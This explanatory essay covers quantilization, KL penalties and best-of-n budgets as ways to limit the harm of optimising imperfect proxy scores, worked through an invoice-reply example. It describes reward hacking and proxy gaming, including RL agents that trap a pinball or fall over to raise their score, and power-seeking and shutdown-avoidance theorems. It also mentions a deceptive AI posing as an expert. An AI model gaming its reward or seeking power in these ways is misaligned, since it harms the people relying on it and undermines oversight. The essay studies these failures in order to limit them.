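# Setting quantile fractions, KL penalties and best-of-n budgets according to decision stakes

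## Proxy scores, reference behaviour and the meaning of stakes

Many AI systems choose what to do by scoring the available actions and favouring those with high scores. For example, a language model that answers customers may draft several replies and send the one a second model rates highest. The score is always an imperfect proxy for what the designers want, because nobody can write down everything a good reply should and should not do, and a model that learns to predict human ratings makes errors.

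Designers therefore often start from ordinary behaviour, such as the replies of human staff or the model's own replies before any optimisation, and limit how far the system may move away from it in search of a higher score. They can set the fraction of top-ranked actions from which a quantilizer samples. They can add a KL penalty during training to keep the model near its starting behaviour. Or they can set n in best-of-n sampling, where the system draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A loose setting usually gives better results but occasionally leads to a harm that the score leaves out, while a tight setting gives up some of the improvement. Designers have to decide which setting suits the stakes.

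### An assistant that drafts replies

A company might use an assistant to answer messages from customers and suppliers. Most messages are routine questions about deliveries, but a few are invoices, and a reply to an invoice can authorise a payment. Software that can make payments is already in use. In June 2026, Visa built its payment network into ChatGPT so that the chatbot could complete purchases as well as recommend them (Los Angeles Times, *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*, 2026).

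The company's assistant can write three kinds of draft. The figures are invented, and simple enough to check by hand.

| Draft | Proxy score | Share before optimisation | Share after optimisation | Ratio of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and correct | €1 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Thorough and correct | €2 | 9.9% | 49% | 4.9 |
| Thorough, with an unchecked promise | €3 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |

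The *proxy score* is the computable measure that the assistant optimises, here a reward model's estimate of what a reply is worth to the company. Drafts with an unchecked promise score highest because the clerks whose ratings trained the reward model liked replies that settled a matter at once. The promise in a reply to an invoice is to pay €500 that the company does not owe, and the promise in a reply to a routine question is a delivery date the warehouse cannot meet, which costs €5 to put right.

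Those losses are the *hidden cost*, the harm that the score leaves out, which is zero for the other two drafts. The *true value* of a reply is what the company cares about, so the bad invoice reply has a true value of €3 minus €500. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, similarly splits performance into an explicit reward that the system receives and an implicit one that it does not. True value is hard to measure outside invented examples. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models to imitate it.

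The shares before optimisation make up the *reference distribution*, the system's starting behaviour. Its expected hidden cost is the *base cost*, k. For invoices, one draft in a thousand loses €500, so k is 50 cents per reply. For routine messages, k is half a cent.

Carey argues that the reference distribution can be trustworthy even when the score isn't, because a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions and still show it in the demonstrations. Clerks may never have written down "check that we owe the money", but they mostly did check. This argument assumes that the clerks were careful. Somebody must also estimate k, which is difficult for rare harms. Payment fraud gives a rough idea of the magnitudes. The European Central Bank (ECB) put the fraud rate on credit transfers in the European Economic Area at 0.001% for 2024, or €1 in every €100,000. At that rate, a €500 transfer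 would carry a base cost of half a cent, a hundredth of the figure in the example.

### Two measures of distance from the reference

Optimisation moved the assistant from the first column of shares to the second. The usual measure of such a move is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each draft, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average those logarithms using the new probabilities:

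$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)}$$

Here π is the optimised behaviour and π_ref is the reference. The brief drafts contribute −0.29, the thorough ones 0.78 and the bad ones 0.02, for a total of 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The *maximum probability ratio*, M, is cruder. It is the largest factor by which any single action became more likely. The essay *When to use quantilization* writes this as the maximum of p_S(a)/p_D(a). In the table, M is 10 because the bad draft's probability rose from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. If the optimised system ever takes an action that the reference distribution never contains, that action's ratio is infinite.

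The two measures can differ greatly on the same change. Expected hidden cost on invoices rose tenfold, from 50 cents to €5, and the bad draft caused all of the rise, yet it accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.51 nats. The figure in nats is an average over everything the assistant writes, so common drafts dominate it. M caps the damage directly, because expected hidden cost cannot exceed M times k if no action becomes more than M times as likely and hidden costs are never negative.

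### Why high scores select for errors

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The name covers several mechanisms, and the differences matter here because some only give disappointing results while others cause harm.

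The mildest needs only noise. Auction theorists call it the *winner's curse*. In an example from *Goodhart's Curse*, an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus a random error that is as likely to be high as low. No bidder is biased, but the winner is probably someone who erred upward. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens in decision analysis. If an analyst estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

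Choosing from more drafts makes the exaggeration larger. Suppose the assistant's drafts were all equally good, and each score were off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of €1. On average, the best-scoring of ten drafts would look €1.54 better than it is, and the best-scoring of a hundred would look €2.51 better. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that best-of-n sampling has this structure.

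An inflated estimate is not yet a bad choice. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, makes this point about decision trees, where the curse lies in the optimistic valuation and the decisions themselves may be perfectly sound. Gao and colleagues give the arithmetic for a simple case. Let the score be true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Then the part of a high score that is real is

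$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With equal variances, a draft that scores €4 above average is expected to be €2 better than average. The other half of the apparent gain is noise, but a still higher score would predict a still better draft. If all errors were like this, there would be no need to restrain the system for safety, and the only reason to stop searching would be the cost.

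Errors may also be larger for some actions than for others. *Goodhart's Curse* gives a second example, with five options truly worth $10, which an agent estimates to within about $2, and five truly worth −$20, which it estimates with a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but the highest is usually one of the least certain. An agent that takes the highest estimate will therefore choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten, for an average result near −$17. Picking at random would average −$5.

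The effect of optimising a proxy score also depends on how its error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a very weak form of the law when errors are normal. The law can become strong when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are too common for any exponential bound. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. A reward model that is slightly wrong about every draft is therefore less worrying than one that is very wrong about one draft in ten thousand.

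Last, a score may be accurate on ordinary actions and fail on unusual ones, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops helping readers. They expected this mechanism to be the main reason true quality in their experiments first rose and then fell. Tests under weak optimisation may not reveal this failure, because it may appear only once optimisation is strong enough to reach a different region (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

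With invoices, some people also want the score to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant list a separate, adversarial class of Goodhart effects for agents with their own goals, and a fraudster who learns which invoices draw approving replies fits it well. The reference distribution is then no longer a safe guide either, because the clerks' record was made before the fraudster adapted.

### Three settings, and which way is stronger

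A quantilizer ranks the reference distribution by proxy score and samples at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* announcement describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, with an expected cost at most 1/q times that of the reference. Training with a KL penalty maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, so the KL coefficient β sets how much the average score must rise to justify each extra nat of divergence. (Khalaf and colleagues write this coefficient as 1/λ.) Best-of-n draws n candidates from the reference distribution and returns the one with the highest score. Smaller q, smaller β and larger n all mean stronger optimisation. All three methods reproduce the reference distribution at their weakest settings, which are q =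 1, n = 1 and the limit as β grows. Between these extremes, there is no fixed conversion between the three parameters. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they warn against using KL to compare the two.

### What it means for stakes to rise

*Stakes* here means the size of the possible hidden cost relative to the benefit of a better choice. A thorough reply is worth €1 more than a brief one. A bad invoice reply loses €500 and a bad routine reply loses €5, so the stakes are a hundred times higher for invoices.

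The optimisation in the table raises the average score by 41 cents per reply whatever the message. With the same assistant, score and setting, it adds 4.5 cents of hidden cost on routine messages, leaving the company about 36 cents better off, but €4.50 on invoices, leaving it about €4.09 worse off. The company breaks even when a bad reply costs around €45.

The calculation should also account for whether the harm can be undone. If the bank could recover four in five mistaken payments, the expected loss from each would fall to €100, which is still too much for this setting. Customers complain about routine errors, so the company can retrain the assistant before small losses add up. Retraining would come too late after a single payment large enough to bankrupt the company.

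People say that "the stakes have gone up" in at least three situations, which call for different responses.

Benefits and harms may grow together. Suppose the company moves to contracts ten times the size, so that thoroughness is worth €10 and a mistaken payment loses €5,000. Every figure in the comparison is now ten times larger, and the ranking of the settings stays the same, at least for a company that cares about averages and can survive the loss. By the definition above, the stakes have not changed. Only β needs adjusting, because it is measured in units of score and must also grow tenfold to keep the behaviour the same.

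The case for weaker optimisation is clearest when only the harms grow. If the assistant starts to handle €50,000 invoices while a thorough reply is still worth only €1 more than a brief one, the same optimisation adds €450 of hidden cost per reply for the same 41-cent benefit.

Somebody may instead impose a fixed limit on acceptable harm. An auditor might rule that expected hidden cost must stay below €1 per invoice reply. Since k is 50 cents, the company can meet that limit by keeping M below 2, whatever a thorough reply is worth. European payment rules use a similar limit, letting a payment provider skip the customer's second identity check on a remote card payment if the provider's fraud rate is low enough. The European Banking Authority (EBA) gives the ceiling as 0.13% for payments up to €100 and 0.06% for payments up to €250. The draft annex in EBA (2017) continues to 0.01% at €500.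 Multiplying each rate by its amount gives expected losses of 13 cents, 15 cents and 5 cents. The regulator held the tolerated loss per payment roughly level up to €250, then cut it by two-thirds by lowering the permitted rate faster than the payments grew.

A spending cap shrinks the largest loss an AI agent can cause but leaves the agent free to optimise as hard as before. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* describes a British trial in which an agent paid from a customer's bank account within one limit per transaction and another per month. For the invoice assistant, a €40 cap on what a reply can authorise would bring the worst case below the €45 break-even point, so the company could keep the stronger setting.

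## The quantile fraction and its bound on hidden cost

A spending cap only covers losses that somebody has thought of and can count in money. The quantile fraction limits how much more often the assistant takes any given action than its base distribution would, so it also covers harms that nobody has identified. The abstract of Jessica Taylor's paper gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. No designer can list every such side effect, but human traders rarely crash markets, so a system that stays close enough to what they do will rarely crash them either.

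### Drawing an action by hand

A *q-quantilizer* samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by proxy score. That fraction is a share of probability, so a common action takes up more of it than a rare one. The quantilizer's probabilities are

$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \pi_{ref}(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cut-off} \\ \text{the probability left over} & \text{if } a \text{ sits at the cut-off} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it} \end{cases}$$

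With q = 0.2, the invoice assistant draws its reply from the top 20% of drafts by score. Drafts with an unchecked promise score highest and fill 0.1 of those 20 percentage points. Thorough and correct drafts come next and fill 9.9, and brief drafts fill the remaining 10. A reader can draw one reply by hand by picking a random number between 0 and 20. A number up to 0.1 gives a draft with an unchecked promise, a number between 0.1 and 10 gives a thorough draft, and a number above 10, such as 13.7, gives a brief one.

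The same procedure gives the following results for other values of q. The hidden costs are those for invoices.

| q | Brief | Thorough | Unchecked promise | Average score | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | €1.10 | €0.50 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | €1.20 | €1 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% | €1.51 | €2.50 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | €2.01 | €5 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | €2.10 | €50 |
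| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | €3.00 | €500 |

Halving q from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 50 cents to the average score and doubles the hidden cost. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the hidden cost by ten but adds only 9 cents, because thorough drafts already filled almost all of the top tenth. The best row depends on k and on how much a better reply is worth.

Nobody can write out such a table for a real language model, because it has too many possible replies. The practical version is to draw a large batch of replies from the reference distribution, score them, and pick one at random from the top fraction q. For q = 0.1, the assistant could write 1,000 drafts and send one of the top 100. The work grows roughly in proportion to 1/q, since at q = 0.001 the same 1,000 drafts would leave only one candidate.

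### Why expected hidden cost stays below k/q

The proof takes two steps. Sampling from the top fraction q makes every action above the cut-off exactly 1/q times as likely as before. The action at the cut-off gains less than that or the same, and actions below it disappear. So for every action,

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_{ref}(a)}{q}$$

and the maximum probability ratio M is at most 1/q. Now multiply both sides by the hidden cost C(a), which is never negative, and add up over all actions:

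$$E_{Q_q}[C] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_{ref}(a)\,C(a) = \frac{k}{q}$$

With k at 50 cents and q at 0.1, expected hidden cost is at most €5. It equals the bound in this and every other row of the table because the one harmful draft also has the highest score. Other arrangements of scores and costs would give a lower expected cost. For example, if hidden cost were unrelated to the score, the expected cost would stay at 50 cents however small q became.

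The argument depends only on k, not on what the harm is, so it can cover strategies that no designer foresaw. In MIRI's example, a system asked to reduce cancer rates could do so by increasing some other terminal illness. This plan might get a high rating from an imperfect score, but people almost never attempt anything like it, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour will almost never choose it.

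Quantilizing also deals with an old objection to *satisficing*, the policy of accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximiser and let it decide, since a maximiser would surely clear the threshold. A quantilizer could do this too, but if delegating to a maximiser has probability 1 in 100,000 under the reference distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer will do it with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

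The bound applies to the average cost. The worst single reply at q = 0.1 still loses €500. A thousand replies can also have a thousand times the expected cost of one, so a limit that seems acceptable for one decision may allow too much loss over a year.

### The optimality theorem

Many other rules would keep M at 10 or less. Taylor proved that none of them has a better guarantee than a quantilizer if all that is known about the hidden cost is its average, k, under the reference distribution. The title of a September 2015 post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page summarizes the result: "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint."

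To see why, imagine that an adversary gets to choose the hidden cost after seeing the rule. The adversary must respect k but is otherwise free. Against any rule S, it looks for the action a\* whose probability has risen by the largest factor, M, and puts all of the cost there:

$$C(a^*) = \frac{k}{\pi_{ref}(a^*)}, \qquad C(a) = 0 \text{ for every other action}$$

The reference distribution still has an expected hidden cost of k, as required. The rule S takes a\* M times as often, so its expected hidden cost is M times k. The adversary can do this much damage whatever the rule.

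So the worst case depends on M alone. To get the highest average score for a given M, we raise the probability of the best-scoring action as far as M permits, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This procedure is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

The optimised assistant from the earlier example could score higher without raising its M of 10. It averages €1.51, while a 0.1-quantilizer with the same M averages €2.01. The adversary can cost either of them €5 on invoices. The theorem doesn't imply that q should be 0.1, and the best quantilizer may be the one with q = 1, which reproduces the reference distribution.

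A rule has no guarantee if it ever takes an action that the reference distribution never contains, because the adversary can make that action as costly as it likes without changing k. Carey points out that this happens easily when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a robot's joint, because any exact angle has probability zero under the reference distribution. A system that picks a single best angle therefore has no limit on its worst case, even if it chose the angle by maximising a weighted sum of the score and the resemblance to human behaviour. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it samples from a range of angles.

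If a quantilizer also discards the very top of the ranking, where the suspiciously good actions are, its guarantee gets slightly worse. In the invoice example, dropping the top 0.1% removes every bad promise, but the theorem allows for an adversary that can put the cost on other drafts. If the assistant sampled only from the 9.9% of thorough drafts, the adversary could move the cost to those, at about €5.05 each. The assistant's score would also be slightly lower.

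The right view depends on what the designers know. A reply in *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* accepts trimming the upper end when disasters sit at, say, the 99.99th percentile of the score and the task needs only the 99th, as with stacking blocks. If the designers knew the distributions of true value and of a heavy-tailed error, they could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there. But small mistakes about those distributions can change the answer a great deal. The quantilizer's guarantee requires only one number, k.

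### What the score leaves out may also be good

All of this assumes that the part of value missing from the score is a cost. Carey relaxes this assumption in a *robust reward problem*, which consists of a set of actions, an explicit reward (the proxy score), human demonstrations (the reference distribution), and a set of possible implicit rewards. Implicit reward is hidden cost with the sign reversed, except that it can also be positive. We know only that its average over the demonstrations is at least −k. The best rule depends on how high and how low the implicit reward could be.

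| Implicit reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c, no limit on how bad | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −L, no limit on how good | Optimising or imitating, whichever figure is higher | Highest score − L, or average reference score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | Average reference score − k |

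The first row gives Taylor's original bound when c is zero. A positive c weakens the bound because unrecorded benefits can offset unrecorded losses in the demonstrations' average. Suppose every ordinary reply earned €2 of goodwill that the score ignores. The demonstrations could still average minus 50 cents if a bad promise lost €2,498 rather than €500. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes such a promise in 1% of its replies would then have an average implicit reward of minus €23 instead of minus €5.

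A larger c soon makes the guarantee worthless. For example, clerks might sometimes reply to an invoice by asking the supplier to confirm its bank details. Such a draft scores low because it settles nothing, but it occasionally stops a fraud worth thousands of euros. A quantilizer with a small q will stop writing these drafts, and at q = 0.1, allowing for that loss means subtracting nine times c from the guarantee.

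In the second row, the possible loss is limited to L and the possible benefit is unlimited. The demonstrations might then look harmless only because one low-scoring action has a huge benefit that offsets a loss of L from every other action. A rule that moves partly away from the demonstrations gets a mixture of the imitator's guarantee and the optimiser's, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. With the invoice figures, imitation guarantees €1.10 minus 50 cents, or 60 cents. The optimiser always sends the €3 draft and guarantees €3 minus L, which is more than 60 cents only if L is less than €2.40.

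The quantilizer fails here because the hidden benefit is unlimited. A limit on losses alone would not cause this failure. If hidden costs always fall between €0 and €500, a quantilizer's expected hidden cost stays below both k/q and €500.

If losses and gains are both unlimited, the adversary can make any departure from the demonstrations lose an arbitrarily large amount. It assigns a loss to an action that the system takes more often than people do and a gain to one that the system takes less often, choosing amounts that cancel out in the demonstrations. For example, suppose each thorough draft loses €10.10 and each brief draft earns €1.11. The clerks break even, while a 0.1-quantilizer, which writes no brief drafts, loses €10 per reply. If both figures were a thousand times larger, the clerks would still break even and the quantilizer would lose €10,000 per reply.

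For an autonomous system with wide-ranging effects on the world, this last case seems the most realistic, and only imitation has a guarantee in it. The case that favors the quantilizer is more plausible for narrow jobs. It requires that everything important be in either the score or the demonstrations, and that the low-scoring actions the system gives up include no rare but very valuable ones. Answering routine questions about deliveries probably meets these conditions, but answering invoices may not, if some of the clerks' dull replies prevent fraud.

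### Quantilizers that learned from demonstrations

Carey tested the idea in 2019 on three simulated games, changing each one so that the score the system received, the proxy score, differed from the performance the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should finish as fast as possible, but the proxy score rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and travel forwards, but the proxy score is how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy score is the ordinary game score. The designer would deduct a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce and earn points forever.

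The quantilizers learned by *behavioural cloning*, which means training a neural network to predict what a human player does next. They trained only on the top fraction q of the human games, ranked by proxy score. Carey compared them with an imitator trained on all the games and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise the proxy score.

| Game | Human games | What the reinforcement learning agent did | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
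|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

(The Hopper total is Carey's. The contributions of its two players add up to 3,735.) The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each, although the methods description gives a narrower range of 0.125 to 0.5.

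In all three games the reinforcement learning agent earned a high proxy score but performed badly, and the quantilizers outperformed it. This is a real success, especially because theory offered no guarantee in two of the games. However, the quantilizers beat imitation only in Hopper, and there only at the smallest q. A designer who has the demonstrations can always imitate them, and in the other two games this would have been the better choice. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks therefore holds across all three games only for the reinforcement learning baseline.

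The pattern is also the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Quantilizers have a guarantee only in Video Pinball, where the implicit reward has an upper limit, yet they did worse than the imitator there. Carey suggests two reasons why practice might depart from the theorem: the system is trained on a sample of human games rather than the distribution they came from, and the trained network only approximates a quantilizer. Sample size may explain much of the difference. At q = 0.01, the network had about four games to learn from in Video Pinball and nine in Mountain Car, compared with 38 in Hopper. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't reliably raise even the proxy score.

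Hopper also shows an advantage of selecting from human behaviour. People who lean forward more in the game tend to perform better, but the reinforcement learning agent leaned on purpose and fell. *Embedded Agency* calls this causal Goodhart, where raising a measure fails to achieve the goal because the measure doesn't cause it, as when somebody carries an umbrella to make it rain. The quantilizer copied whole games by the players who leaned most, so it also copied whatever else those players were doing right.

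Other versions are more theoretical. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, studies a robot that reads inflated rewards in some places, such as the shower. Their quantilising agent visits every state, lists those where the observed reward exceeds a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If the shower is the only corrupt state among a hundred on the list, the agent has a 1% chance of ending up there, whereas a maximiser would go straight there if it had the highest reading. They prove that average regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) approaches zero as the corrupt share of states shrinks. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, by Vanessa Kosoy, extends the bound to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy. Carey also notes that researchers in model-based planning independently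 rediscovered quantilising as a way to avoid plans that look good only because the system's model of the world is wrong.

The batch procedure described earlier is easy to build with a language model and a reward model, but LessWrong's page, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Setting q too large or too small

Bounding hidden cost doesn't guarantee good results, and q can be too large or too small. If q is too large, mediocre actions fill most of the top fraction and the system achieves little. At q = 0.5, for example, the assistant still writes brief replies four times in five. If q is too small, everything left in the top fraction may be harmful, like the promises at q = 0.001. For some tasks no q works, because only harmful actions score well.

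One alternative is to sample from all actions whose score is within, say, 10% of the maximum. This excludes mediocre actions however common they are, but it is more prone to the opposite failure. Only the promises score within 10% of the €3 maximum, so the assistant would always make a promise.

Capping the score helps with both designs. Suppose the company caps each reply's score at €2. Thorough drafts and unchecked promises now tie for the top score, and if the system breaks ties at random in proportion to the reference distribution, it sends 99 thorough drafts for every promise. Shrinking q from 0.1 to 0.01 then leaves the expected hidden cost at €5, whereas it rose to €50 without the cap. The cap only works if the designers know that a safe action can reach it. They know this for customer replies because clerks write thorough and correct ones every day, but they would be guessing for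 a task that no person has ever managed.

According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when even the common actions in the reference distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Is a quantilizer a maximiser with a short leash?

One critic has argued that a quantilizer is in practice a perfect maximiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, or about ten bits for q = 0.001. If the claim is right, quantilizing adds nothing to the older proposal of confining a powerful AI and restricting its output, which many researchers had already judged inadequate.

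A quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ matches a maximiser that can choose any strategy that takes n bits to write down, up to a constant number of extra bits. There are about 2ⁿ such strategies, so if strategies come from random strings of bits, the best one turns up roughly once in every 2ⁿ draws. A quantilizer with q slightly below 1/2ⁿ must therefore do at least as well as the maximiser. Conversely, suppose a random number generator produces a list of strategies. If the list is a few times 2ⁿ entries long, at least one entry will almost certainly belong to the top 1/2ⁿ, and a maximiser can specify its position using about n bits.

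The mathematics looks sound, but the conclusion depends on drawing strategies from random strings. If a robot is meant to make coffee, almost all random motor commands would just make it twitch on the floor. A quantilizer drawing from those commands would need an astronomically small q to make any coffee, and with q that small the bound k/q permits almost anything. Suppose instead that people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 based on their behaviour should make coffee reliably. It is equivalent to a maximiser with two bits of output, but those bits can only choose among four ordinary attempts by a human operator. The equivalence then seems reassuring, since that choice leaves the AI little room to do anything strange.

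### Power-seeking and the reference distribution

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that even systems that hold back from full optimisation tend to gain power and keep their options open if they are *retargetable*. A system is retargetable if a change of goal can redirect it from one outcome to another.

In Turner and Tadepalli's simplest illustration, Pac-Man can either run into a ghost and die at once, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six orders. In four of them, a fruit has the highest value, so Pac-Man does best to survive. More generally, if surviving opens up n times as many equivalent options as dying, then at least n times as many goals favour survival as favour death. They prove this for maximisers, satisficers, agents that take the best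 of a few random options, and quantilizers.

For quantilizers, however, the proof assumes a uniform reference distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely before optimisation. Changing that assumption can reverse the result. Suppose Pac-Man's ordinary behaviour runs into the ghost 98% of the time and reaches each of the two fruits 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double the fruits' combined share, from 2% to 4%. It therefore runs into the ghost at least 96% of the time, however its goal ranks the three outcomes. If running into the ghost stands for accepting shutdown, a reference distribution in which shutdown is normal protects against a badly chosen goal.

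This reply has a gap, which Turner pointed out when first extending the theorems. Operators will rerun a system that does nothing useful until it does something useful. If 999 in every 1,000 plans in the reference distribution are harmless and useless, and half of the remaining ones work by grabbing resources, the base cost looks tiny. But operators who keep only the useful plans will get a resource-grabbing one half the time. The reference distribution therefore has to be safe among the actions that accomplish the task, which is a much stronger requirement than being safe on average.

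### Finding a safe reference distribution

Most of these replies depend on the reference distribution, and nobody knows how to specify a safe one. The obvious substitute is a model trained on human behaviour. A language model could continue a prompt describing a good and careful person about to attempt the task, and the quantilizer could choose among the continuations.

The bound then applies to the model's behaviour, not that of the people it learned from. If clerks make unchecked promises in 0.1% of replies and the model trained on them does so in 0.3%, k rises from €0.50 to €1.50, and the limit at q = 0.1 rises from €5 to €15. The prompt may also pick out the wrong kind of person, since someone who merely thinks he is good and careful would fit it just as well.

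Harder tasks make this worse. Asking the model to imitate an exceptionally capable biologist gets more ability out of it, but also more capacity for harm. At very small q, the quantilizer chooses among the model's rarest outputs, some of which may imitate something other than a human expert, such as a deceptive AI posing as one. Defenders answer that quantilizers were only meant for cases where the reference distribution is safe and mild filtering is enough. This seems fair, but it rules out tasks that no person can do, which are the ones people would most like help with.

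A model that could predict exactly what a clerk would write would put nearly all of its probability on one draft, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose between. One suggested remedy is to vary whatever the clerk would regard as chance, such as which option came to mind first. People leave many good plans untried because they never thought of them, and choosing one of those plans need not overrule anyone's judgement that it was bad.

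## The KL penalty and which harms it limits

The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which limits the average departure from the reference distribution rather than the largest. Limiting the average and limiting the largest protect about equally well against harms that are already common in the reference distribution, but for rare harms the protection can differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

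### The objective and its optimum

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = E_{\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where r(a) is the proxy score of action a. To find the best policy, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{ref}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln(π\*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of r in the objective, the reference distribution cancels and leaves

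$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. If one action scores β higher than another, π\* multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e, or about 2.7.

For the invoice assistant, with β in euros of score per nat, the formula gives the following.

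| β | Brief | Thorough | Unchecked promise | Average score | Expected hidden cost | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | 84.4% | 15.3% | 0.26% | €1.16 | €1.28 | 0.015 |
| €1 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.63% | €1.24 | €3.14 | 0.079 |
| €0.50 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | €1.50 | €16.19 | 0.47 |
| €0.25 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | €2.22 | €160.51 | 2.67 |

The quantilizer with q = 0.2 also averages about €1.50, but its expected hidden cost is €2.50, compared with €16.19 for the KL optimum with β at 50 cents. The quantilizer makes thorough drafts and unchecked promises five times as likely as before. The KL optimum makes thorough drafts about four times as likely and unchecked promises 32 times as likely, because its exponential weight keeps rising with the score. This is a bad case for the KL penalty because the harmful draft happens to score highest, but one would expect errors to be concentrated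 at high scores.

Without a KL term, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model, and that in practice the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive. They interpret the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This explains why penalised models keep writing natural prose, but Korbak et al. acknowledge that it offers little help in choosing β.

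The formula does give a cap on the maximum probability ratio. The ratio for any action is exp(r(a)/β)/Z, and Z is an average of such exponentials, so it cannot be smaller than the one for the lowest score. If the scores span a range R, then

$$M \le e^{R/\beta}$$

and expected hidden cost is at most k times that. The invoice scores span €2, so β = €1 caps M at 7.4, and the actual figure is 6.3. A company that wanted M below 10 could set β to R/ln 10, or 87 cents. Its replies would then average €1.27, compared with €2.01 for the 0.1-quantilizer under the same cap.

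At the values of β that developers use, the cap on M is too high to limit much. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper, scaled the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 on reference text and set β to 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. If the scores spanned only four standard deviations, β = 0.1 would cap M at e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

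### Fixing the price or fixing the distance

With a fixed β, the penalty per nat of KL divergence is constant, and how far the policy moves depends on the scores. A KL budget instead limits the divergence directly, and the penalty per nat varies. When the budget is too small for the policy to maximize the score, the optimum has the same exponential form as before, with β set so that the divergence equals the budget.

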